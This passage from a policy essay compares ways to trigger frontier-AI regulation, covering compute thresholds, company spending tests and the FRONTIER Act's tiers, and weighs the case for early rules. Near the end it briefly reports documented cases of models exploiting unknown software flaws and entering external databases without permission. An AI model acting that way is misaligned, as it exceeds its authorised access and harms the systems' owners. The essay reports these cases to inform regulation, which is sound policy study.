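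Reductions in training compute are easy to confuse with reductions in the compute needed to answer questions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, compares three estimates and remarks on how well they agree. Epoch AI had found that the compute needed for training halved every eight months, a little under a threefold reduction each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold. But the Gundlach figure, which comes from prices after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, measures the fall in computation needed to *answer* a question of given difficulty, not to train a model. Its agreement with the other two is therefore weaker evidence for a threefold fall in training compute than it looks.

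Prices don't measure how quickly a training threshold goes out of date, but they still matter to a regulator because a dangerous ability that costs a dollar to use will reach more people than one that costs a thousand.

### Ability from outside the big training run

Even an accurate count of training compute would not fully reflect how capable recent models are. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning that taught o3 to reason at length before answering. This training counts toward the legal total, but it can add far more capability per operation than more pretraining would. On Epoch AI's own index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared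 with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Replacing compute with pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki has proposed as a shared yardstick for the industry, would not solve this. Writing on behalf of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, so GPT-4o and o3 would look like the same model.

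A reasoning model also does better when it can spend longer on a question, and none of that computation counts toward the thresholds. Aguirre estimates that o3 spent as much as 10^22 operations on a single puzzle. Ten thousand such puzzles would use as much computation as training a model at the American threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but might take only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. The smaller model would be expensive to use, which limits how many people could misuse it, but a well-funded group might need to ask only a few questions.

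Developers can also use a large model's answers to train a small one. This method, called distillation, skips much of the work of discovering what the answers should be. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. If the law counts only the small model's own training, a distilled model can fall far below the threshold while keeping most of the capabilities that made the original a concern. New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models at first, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were already within a year of the frontier on benchmarks.

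### Too many models and too few

A fixed threshold can cover weak models and also miss capable ones. The European threshold of 10^25 covers GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which is no longer impressive. Epoch AI's list also includes Inflection-2, a largely forgotten model from the same year that is almost exactly at the threshold, and video generators such as Sora, which may not count as general-purpose models. The EU lets developers argue that such a model poses no systemic risk, but the burden is on them. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari summarizes, recommend that Europe raise its threshold to 10^26.

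Raising the threshold would exclude other models. If Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimate is right, GPT-4.5 was below 10^26 operations, and so was GPT-5, which used less compute. Yet GPT-5 was one of the strongest models when it came out in August 2025. California's threshold would cover Grok 3, which came out six months earlier and used several times as much compute. If GPT-4.5 was above 10^26, as in the later list, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether GPT-5 was too. Either possibility is a problem for a law that is supposed to identify the most capable models.

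In October 2026 the dispute moved to Washington, where Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25. David Sacks, a venture capitalist Trump chose as his AI adviser after the 2024 election, asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier, but warned that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm startups.

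Sacks is right that the number of covered models would grow. A training run of 10^25 FLOP probably cost around 10 million dollars in early 2025, judging by Anthropic's disclosures about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a well-funded startup can raise that. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration. Kumar and Manning's high forecast for the end of 2028 is 306 models worldwide, several of which will come from the same few companies. Most AI startups build products on other companies' models and never train one of this size. A rule that treated every light modification of a large model as a new frontier model would threaten them more, but that depends on what the rule counts rather than where it sets the threshold.

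His complaint leaves out an argument for 10^25. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 can do about what a model trained with 10^26 could do in late 2025. Lowering the threshold tenfold would then only restore the coverage lost to a year of better methods. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the models of late 2025 were dangerous enough to regulate, and the compute figure doesn't measure danger.

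### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report behind SB 53, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and says lawmakers should be ready to replace both the number and the measure itself. Arnold and Bernardo compare a threshold to a speed limit, where lawmakers have to pick a number even though nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles per hour. They expect any figure to become obsolete and recommend using compute as an "initial filter", then using capability tests to decide what happens to the models it catches.

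They also think that critics exaggerate how much reasoning models have changed. Extra thinking time improves large models as well as small ones, and for any given amount of it, the model with more training tends to do better. The largest models are also the most likely to reach many users and to have unexpected abilities. So compute remains a good guide to which of this year's models deserve attention first. It is much worse for comparing a model with one from two years ago, which a fixed threshold in a statute requires.

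Maldonado would go further and have the federal government develop a definition based on dangerous abilities and update it as the technology changes. Such a definition would track risk more closely, but officials would still need a measure like compute to decide whom to test, so the two proposals differ less than they seem to.

Tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so that mistake may go unnoticed until someone misuses the model. This is a reason to set the threshold low and keep the first duty light. A bill that began with a short set of standard tests could reasonably start at 10^25 or lower, but one that began with a yearly outside audit would give Sacks's startups a real grievance at the same threshold.

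## Should the law cover companies rather than models?

A compute threshold requires someone to measure each model, and a new training method can make the measurement misleading. An entity-based trigger instead depends on a feature of the developer, such as its revenue or its spending on AI research. Once a developer meets that test, its duties can cover everything it does with advanced AI, including work that never becomes a product. SB 53 works partly this way, since its heavier duties apply only to frontier developers above a yearly revenue threshold.

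### The case for covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that whether the law applies should depend mainly on the company. Dean Ball is a policy writer who joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. They begin with ways a developer could cause a disaster. It might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent this. In these cases the danger comes from the company's conduct, which an inspector who examined only its models would miss.

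Even when the danger involves models, it may not come from any single one. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that lacks secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Each might seem safe alone, but someone who could use both might get serious help with a weapon. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, although none of them is near a compute threshold. If a developer used a model privately to trade on financial markets, the risk would depend partly on the developer's staff, strategies and other software.

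Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore think AI developers resemble banks more than drug companies. Regulating each drug makes sense because a drug company usually cannot make a pill riskier after shipping it. But a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product dangerous, so regulators supervise the bank. The developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users needs the same constant supervision.

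So far, the argument for covering companies is stronger on what duties the law should impose than on what should trigger them. A law could use compute to identify the companies and then regulate their security, hiring and internal use of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this hybrid would keep many of the benefits of regulating companies, and say it could be a sensible step toward a full company test.

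Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for changing the trigger itself because companies change more slowly than techniques. One of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A compute threshold at that level would have missed it, but a test based on company spending would still have covered OpenAI. Future techniques could also make compute hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether all everyday use of a model that keeps learning after release counts as training, and whether to cover cheaper models that use a more efficient design discovered by a covered model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer such questions, but they expect different states to answer them differently and companies to keep their models just below the threshold.

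If a law used a capability trigger, applying only after tests revealed a dangerous ability, a developer could avoid it by not running the tests. A law that covered companies would already apply to the developer, and could require it to report regularly which tests it had run and which new abilities it had found. It would also remove the need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

Finally, a high enough spending threshold exempts small companies, so a startup would not need a compliance department. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, and an agency with few technical experts could concentrate on those firms.

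### One law for language models and whatever follows them

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest sample statutory wording that would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and say that legislators could instead count spending on compute alone or combine several tests.

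A trigger like this would let one law cover both today's models and a future system of a different kind. Suppose a company gave up on language models and built a system that learned by acting in simulated worlds. Nobody knows whether this would take 10^24 operations or 10^28, or whether the result would meet the legal definition of a foundation model. But the company would still be spending billions of dollars, so its duties to secure, test and report on its work would continue, even while the system was only an experiment. Nobody would have to decide whether it was AGI.

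The sample wording is not quite that neutral about technique. It refers to training on "extensive, diverse datasets of natural language or other modalities", so a company whose system learned from very little data could dispute that it applies. A drafter could probably delete that phrase without losing much. The wording also requires an express or foreseeable aim of reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which brings back some of the difficulty of defining AGI. The difficulty is milder here because a court would only have to decide what the company was trying to build, and several leading developers say they are trying to build AGI.

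### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026, H.R. 9925, combines a model test with company tests. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, including Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Another sponsor, Scott Franklin, told Ripon Advance that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) accordingly sets out three tiers, each of which adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

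| Tier | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and tell law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor each year; register with the Commerce Department; send it summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
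| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Hire a federally licensed verifier to assess continuously whether its safety measures are adequate, with reports at least every six months |

The dollar figures are totals for the 36 months and include a company's affiliates. A billion dollars over three years averages $333 million a year, a third of the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample, so the large tier would include companies that their wording would leave out.

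The auditor would check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, as in Illinois. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's other safety measures are good enough, by deciding whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could expose a weak plan, but the judgment is very difficult because the bill does not explain how to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

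According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary could use this power on frontier developers of any size.

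The penalties are far heavier than California's. A violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day, and violating an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day. A company that barely qualified as very large would average about $1.7 billion in yearly revenue. If it ignored one ordinary duty for a year, it could owe $365 million, or more than a fifth of that revenue.

However, the bill loses much of the flexibility that a spending trigger could provide, because spending determines only how strictly a company is regulated, while compute still determines whether it is regulated at all. A company might spend $20 billion on a new kind of AI and have no obligations under the bill if it had never started to train a foundation model above 10^26 operations. If it had, it would remain a frontier developer after changing technique, but its safety framework would only have to cover its frontier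 models, which might not include the new system.

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November 2026, Targeted News Service reported. The July version would have barred states from imposing their own duties on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk, but the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised version, though he and Trahan are still talking. The bill still relies on private verifiers and would let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The changes Hashim and colleagues report do not concern the tiers, and the tier figures above come from the July text.

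### Three invented companies

Three hypothetical companies show how much the choice of test matters. Atlas is a technology giant. Beacon is a well-funded laboratory that has just begun to sell its model. Cricket is a small company with a much more efficient training method, and its model writes software and finds security flaws about as well as Atlas's. All three offer their models in the United States and Europe.

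| | Atlas | Beacon | Cricket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $60 billion | $100 million | $15 million |
| Revenue over 36 months | $150 billion | $200 million | $40 million |
| AI development spending last year | $15 billion | $2 billion | $60 million |
| AI development spending over 36 months | $40 billion | $4 billion | $150 million |
| Training compute of best model | 8 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^24 |
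| **SB 53** | Heavier duties | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| **EU AI Act** | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Very large | Large | Not covered |
| **Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample** | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Every test covers Atlas, and the laws differ most on Beacon. California would treat Beacon as a minor developer because its yearly revenue is below $500 million, even though it spends 20 times its revenue on AI development. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. The EU would give it the same systemic-risk duties as Atlas.

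But Beacon's place in the FRONTIER Act's large tier depends on its sales. If it had sold nothing, it would fall below the $50 million revenue test and drop to the lowest tier, even if its spending rose to $12 billion. If it also kept its model inside the company, it would not have to publish a transparency report, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others. Its main remaining duties would be to report critical safety incidents and obey any emergency order. California's law would require similarly little, and the EU generally exempts models that are not yet on the market.

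So a company could spend billions trying to build superintelligence in private, sell nothing until it succeeded, and avoid most of the duties in all three sets of rules. Only Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample would fully cover it. This is a serious gap for a law concerned with future AI, and Congress could close it by deleting the revenue tests. The tests may be meant to spare universities and nonprofits, but very few of those could spend a billion dollars on AI.

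### A cheap breakthrough by a small company

Cricket is an example of what a spending trigger would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities might spread until models far behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons. They reply that the largest developers would still present distinctive risks, so a law would need to cover them anyway. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had the dangerous systems, a second company-based law might work for those firms. For the more likely case of wide proliferation, they admit they have no very good answer. They would spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, and they worry that strict limits on using or possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

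This is a fair objection to relying on company tests alone, but it doesn't favor a compute threshold, because the American and European thresholds don't cover Cricket either. The European Commission's power to designate a model is the only provision in the example that could bring Cricket under stricter rules. An American law could include a similar power to cover any developer whose model clearly has a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this might be reasonable, but they urge caution while experts disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to recognize them.

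The FRONTIER Act would make the problem harder to fix. The Under Secretary would have to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. Yet the Under Secretary would also have to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

A small company that makes a breakthrough may not stay small, since investors would presumably offer it money. If it began spending $100 million a month, it would reach the large tier's spending test after ten months and then have 90 days to publish its safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample could apply from the start of the year, because it counts planned spending. Planned spending is harder to prove than past spending, but a company that intends to spend a billion dollars usually has budgets and contracts that show it.

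### Whose spending counts?

A company might try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in other areas of law. Banking regulators treat companies under common control as one, and labor law can treat closely linked businesses as a single employer. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious, because so few companies could plausibly claim to be at the frontier.

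The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives counts spending by affiliates, including the full amount of any spending that a company spreads over several years in its accounts instead of expensing immediately. But it defines affiliates as entities that control one another, or share a controller, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this might leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. A court would probably reject such an odd result, and adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove the doubt.

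Other questions are harder. If a data center spends 40 percent of its time training models and the rest answering customers' questions, the developer has to decide how much of the center's cost to count. If an investor supplies computing time in return for shares, the company may not have paid for it in the usual sense. The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a company just below $1 billion could stay out of the large tier by cutting its safety tests. These problems matter mainly for companies near a threshold. Atlas would be four times over the highest spending test, so no plausible accounting method would change its tier.

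The bill counts spending on any kind of AI, including the simplest prediction software, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count only work aimed at broad, human-like abilities. The bill's definition leaves less to argue about, but it works because of the separate compute test. Without that test, a bank that spent heavily on fraud detection might be regulated as a frontier laboratory.

### Foreign developers and open weights

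A spending test is harder to apply abroad. The FRONTIER Act would cover any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce, so a Chinese company that sold access to its model in the United States could qualify as a large frontier developer. American officials would have trouble checking its accounts, especially if a government or parent company paid for its chips and electricity. A billion dollars also pays for more engineering in a country with lower wages. Training compute is hard to verify abroad too, but anyone with access to the finished model can test it. For foreign developers, testing the model is probably more practical than auditing the company.

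The comparison with banks also works less well for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because it cannot monitor every copy or withdraw the model when someone discovers a flaw. Once people have downloaded the weights, the model is more like a pill that has left the factory, and the most useful time to examine it is before release. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by treating the release of weights as a possible substantial modification, which would require a new transparency report. An emergency order could still restrict the developer, but it would do little about the copies people already had.

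Someone who downloads an open model and cheaply removes its safeguards would probably fall outside both the spending tests and the compute test. It would be impractical for a frontier law to cover every such person, so prevention would depend mostly on the original developer's decision about whether to release the weights and on ordinary criminal law.

### Would a company test protect the incumbents?

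Expensive rules can protect rich companies from competitors that cannot afford to comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a high spending threshold reduces this danger, because startups have no duties until they are large. But it shifts some of the burden to companies just above the threshold. If the large tier's duties cost $10 million a year, that would be 3 percent of the average yearly development budget of a company that barely qualified, and less than 0.1 percent of Atlas's. A company approaching the threshold might postpone a project or sell itself to a much larger company that was already paying for auditors.

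The FRONTIER Act's tiers make this less likely. Only the very large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, which is probably the most intrusive of the regular duties. Beacon could more than double its spending before it had to hire one.

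## What is the case for writing the rules before the systems exist?

A spending trigger, or a compute threshold above anything yet trained, can be law for years before it applies to anyone. The argument for writing such rules early has four premises: some of the harm would be permanent, laws and agencies take years to build, AI capabilities can jump within months, and a technology becomes harder to steer once people depend on it. There is a decent objection to each premise, and together the premises support some kinds of early rules much better than others.

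### Harm that nobody can undo

Lawmakers usually learn from accidents. After a product hurts people, an agency bans it or makes the manufacturer change it. This fails if the first accident is too large, or if its cause is something a government can't recall as it would a faulty car, such as a file that thousands of people have copied or a virus that is already spreading. The think tank article *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that a developer may discover that a model is dangerous only after training it. By then somebody can steal the model or release it by mistake, and removing its safety training may cost as little as 200 dollars.

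A good safety record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers discounted warnings partly because the shuttle had launched successfully nine times, and the tenth launch killed its crew. A shuttle with a one in ten chance of failing on each flight would complete nine in a row 39 percent of the time.

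The best objection is that a terrible outcome may be extremely unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, think estimating the probability of a disaster from AGI is meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate, and they don't want policymakers to act on such numbers. They are right that the numbers are speculative, but a legislature that does nothing is also relying on a guess about the risk. Their objection works better against expensive rules, because anyone can justify almost any cost by imagining a bad enough disaster.

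### Years to pass a law, months to train a model

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. International rules also take years, while developers may update their systems monthly or even weekly, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

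Recent AI laws have been faster than many older safety laws, but they still took a while:

| Rule | Starting point | Duties begin | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US seat belt mandate | Volvo introduces the modern belt, 1959 | 1968 | 9 years |
| First US duties based on 10^26 operations in a state law | Anderljung and colleagues' proposal, July 2023 | January 2026 | 2 years 6 months |
| California SB 53 | Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | January 2026 | 1 year 3 months |
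| EU fines for general-purpose models | Enactment, June 2024 | August 2026 | 2 years 2 months |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Passage, December 2024 | January 2026 | 1 year 1 month |
| Illinois audits | Signature, July 2026 | January 2028 | 1 year 6 months |

The last three rows leave out the time it took to write and pass the law. California's 15 months also understate how long the process took, because the state's legislators had already spent a session arguing over SB 1047.

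Forecasts of AGI cover a much wider range. In March 2026, Bengio told Canadian MPs that AGI was about five years away, within a range of two to twenty. A month earlier, Holden Karnofsky, who works on safety policy at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing two of its highest danger thresholds within two years. One concerned weapons of mass destruction and the other AI research. Neither threshold defines AGI, but lawmakers would presumably want a frontier law to cover both.

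If Congress passed a law in June 2027 with the 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act draft, most duties would begin in December 2028. That is ten months after the end of the period Karnofsky described and a little over two years before Bengio's central date. If Congress waited for the dangerous system to appear and then took as long as the United States took to get from the 2023 proposal to SB 53, the duties would take effect two and a half years after the system appeared. Under a twenty-year forecast, Congress would have plenty of time to wait.

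Governments can also move much faster than this when they are frightened. The June 2026 directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models did not need a new statute. Courts can also apply existing laws to new events. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that compromised 5 to 10 percent of the computers on the internet within a day, and a court convicted him under a 1986 computer crime law. But the conviction did not repair the network, and the quality of an emergency order depends on the officials who write it. They need staff who understand the models, access to the companies, and tests that work, none of which can be produced in a week. The slowness of government is therefore a better reason to build an agency early than to write detailed technical rules early.

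How soon rules are needed also depends on how suddenly capabilities improve. *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a 2024 forum post, argues that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models, might make AGI possible within a few months of training. It also quotes an opposing view from Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, who compared such concerns to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920."

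The evidence on AI risk changed while Bommasani and colleagues were revising the expert report behind SB 53. They published a draft in March 2025 and a final version in June. In between, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. However, Anthropic had said in February that its next model might well need those safeguards, which suggests that a law requiring companies to share such forecasts could give the government a few months' notice.

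Experts disagree about how quickly AI will advance. Bommasani and colleagues found some evidence for slow, rapid and extremely rapid advances, and report that some experts expect the worst risks to be decades away while others think large-scale harm could occur within months. Bengio and colleagues think progress could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030. A legislature can write a rule that takes effect when a capability appears without choosing between these views, but it has to choose if the rule takes effect on a fixed date or if the agency to enforce it takes three years to build.

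### Steering a technology that people depend on

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

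Bommasani and colleagues use the internet as their main example. Its designers built the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. By 1976 researchers were warning about security, in an article that recorded 339 computer-related crimes from 1974 with an average loss of $544,000. The government mostly responded to individual incidents. By 2002, when the military sponsored another study, commercial providers had taken over the network, many more people were using it, and the weak protocols had become very hard to replace. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that it was by then too late to secure the foundations.

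The internet example has two weaknesses. First, the report's estimate of what the missed chance cost is confusing, since it includes both millions of dollars a year and consumer losses of 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars. Second, an open, loosely secured network may have spread faster than a tightly secured one would have. Nobody knows what harms, or what useful things, a strict security law in 1976 would have prevented.

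AI models are also easier to change than network protocols in one respect, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or replace it overnight without asking anyone to buy new equipment. Collingridge's point is strongest for models whose weights are public and for infrastructure that would fail without AI. It probably applies to politics too, because an industry with more customers, employees and money can better resist regulation. But early rules can also become entrenched, as the supposedly temporary threshold of 10^26 operations did.

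### The evidence dilemma

Collingridge's problem appears in AI policy as the evidence dilemma, in which regulating early risks entrenching bad rules and waiting risks leaving people unprotected. Faster AI progress worsens both risks, because early rules go out of date sooner and the technology changes more while lawmakers wait.

The California Report recommends starting with rules that produce evidence. Bommasani and colleagues call for public disclosure about how companies build and test models, outside assessments, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm after release. They also want lawmakers to count simulations, tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with injuries that have already happened, because nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

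Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. *Process* rules govern how developers do it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. Poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule now, because process rules improve that understanding. They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, internal and independent risk assessments, records of computing use and incident reports. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of them. The United States had fully adopted one, a government AI institute.

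If lawmakers wait, they may not get the evidence that early rules would produce, because companies have reasons not to write it down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer reports a possible design flaw by email, an opposing lawyer might later show the email to a jury. A legal duty to document risks removes the incentive to leave them unrecorded. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who disagree with much existing frontier AI law about triggers, also think that regulating frontier AI is valuable largely as a way to anticipate dangers and gather evidence before the dangerous properties are clear.

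History supports this approach, though less directly than Bommasani and colleagues suggest. Strong evidence linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research while publicly emphasizing doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In both cases, a duty to disclose internal findings and let outsiders check them could have informed the public much earlier.

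But cigarettes and oil were already on sale, and the companies had the evidence. These cases make a good argument for disclosure about current AI models and a weaker one for regulating systems that nobody has built. Climate change is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted most of the damage before it happened. But those predictions relied on well-understood physics, and nobody has an equally reliable theory of what the next AI model will do.

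The report's examples of successful regulation show that safety rules and a healthy industry can coexist. Seat belts save about 8,900 American lives a year without making cars useless. Builders work under very prescriptive codes that regulators revise as engineering improves, and pesticide regulators re-examine approved chemicals and allow emergency exemptions. But these rules also came after the products. The report also includes no technology that experts feared but that proved harmless, so its cases cannot show how often early action would have been a waste.

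A more practical objection is that evidence may arrive too late even when somebody looks for it. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial to test whether its models would help people with biological work. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Evidence-generating rules therefore need fast sources of information, such as incident reports and access to companies' internal tests, as well as careful studies. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, could cite documented cases of models exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into external databases without permission, risks that had been hypothetical a year earlier.

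### The economics of irreversible choices

Economists can put a value on waiting for information. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when development is permanent and the benefits of preservation are uncertain. They showed that preserving the land has extra value if people may later learn what it is worth, even if the decision-maker is not especially risk-averse. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value.

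In an invented example, a dam would earn 20 if a government built it this year and 18 if it built it next year. By next year, the government will know what the undammed valley is worth. There is a 40 percent chance that the valley is worth 40 and a 60 percent chance that it is worth nothing, so its expected value is 16. Waiting is better than either building now or committing now to keep the valley, because the government can then keep the valley if it proves valuable and build the dam if it doesn't. That plan is worth 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 18, or 26.8. Waiting without learning anything would be worth only 18, so the information adds 8.8.

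If letting a dangerous model spread is like building a dam, in that it is hard to undo, then caution makes sense. A rule that delays the release leaves time to decide before the model is out. This argument applies more to published weights, which nobody can withdraw, than to a model that its developer can switch off.

The same reasoning can favor waiting before regulating. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, connects Arrow and Fisher's idea to the theory of business investment, in which a company may do well to wait before spending money it cannot recover. The OECD notes that policy costs can be irreversible too. If a law makes companies build specialized facilities, or drives a promising laboratory out of business, repealing it will not undo the loss. Irreversibility can therefore be a reason to regulate early or to wait, and how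 strong a reason depends on the rule. A legislature can reverse a reporting duty fairly easily, but not the effects of a decade-long halt to medical research.

The source of the information also matters. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences as time passed, whether or not anyone developed the land. With AI, much of the learning comes from building and using the systems. A total ban would protect the public from a dangerous model but might also prevent researchers from learning how to make one safe. If people learn mostly by using AI, and can reverse its adoption when something goes wrong, faster adoption may be better because it reveals problems sooner.

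*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about the risks of a new technology over time. The best policy in the model is gradual adoption. If the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. This is a useful reply to the claim that a more promising technology always deserves lighter rules, but it depends on the assumption about damage. The model also concerns adoption across the economy, so it does not settle what a developer should be allowed to train.

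### A worked illustration

A simple formula shows what a legislature has to believe for an early rule to be worthwhile:

Gain = p e (1 − m) D − c − m k

Here p is the chance that the danger arrives before a later law could, e is the share of the harm that a rule would prevent if it fit the system that arrives, and m is the chance that it does not fit. D is the size of the harm, c is the cost of the rule, and k is the extra cost if the rule does not fit. The formula assumes that a rule prevents no harm if it does not fit.

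p is smaller than the chance that a dangerous system ever arrives, because it includes only arrivals before a later law could take effect. If a dangerous system has a 40 percent chance of arriving, and a quarter of those arrivals would come before the later law, p is 0.1. p rises if legislation takes longer or if dangerous systems are expected sooner.

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. D is 100 in every row.

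| Rule | p | e | m | c | k | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rule | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Heavy rule that is more likely to fit | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy rule, with more time to legislate later | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Light conditional rule | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Light conditional rule that prevents less | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

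In the first row, the rule prevents an expected 1.5 of harm. It costs 1, plus an expected 0.5 for the possible misfit, so the gain is zero. A light rule that applies only under certain conditions prevents the same 1.5 but costs 0.3 in total, for a gain of 1.2. It would break even at a p of only 0.02.

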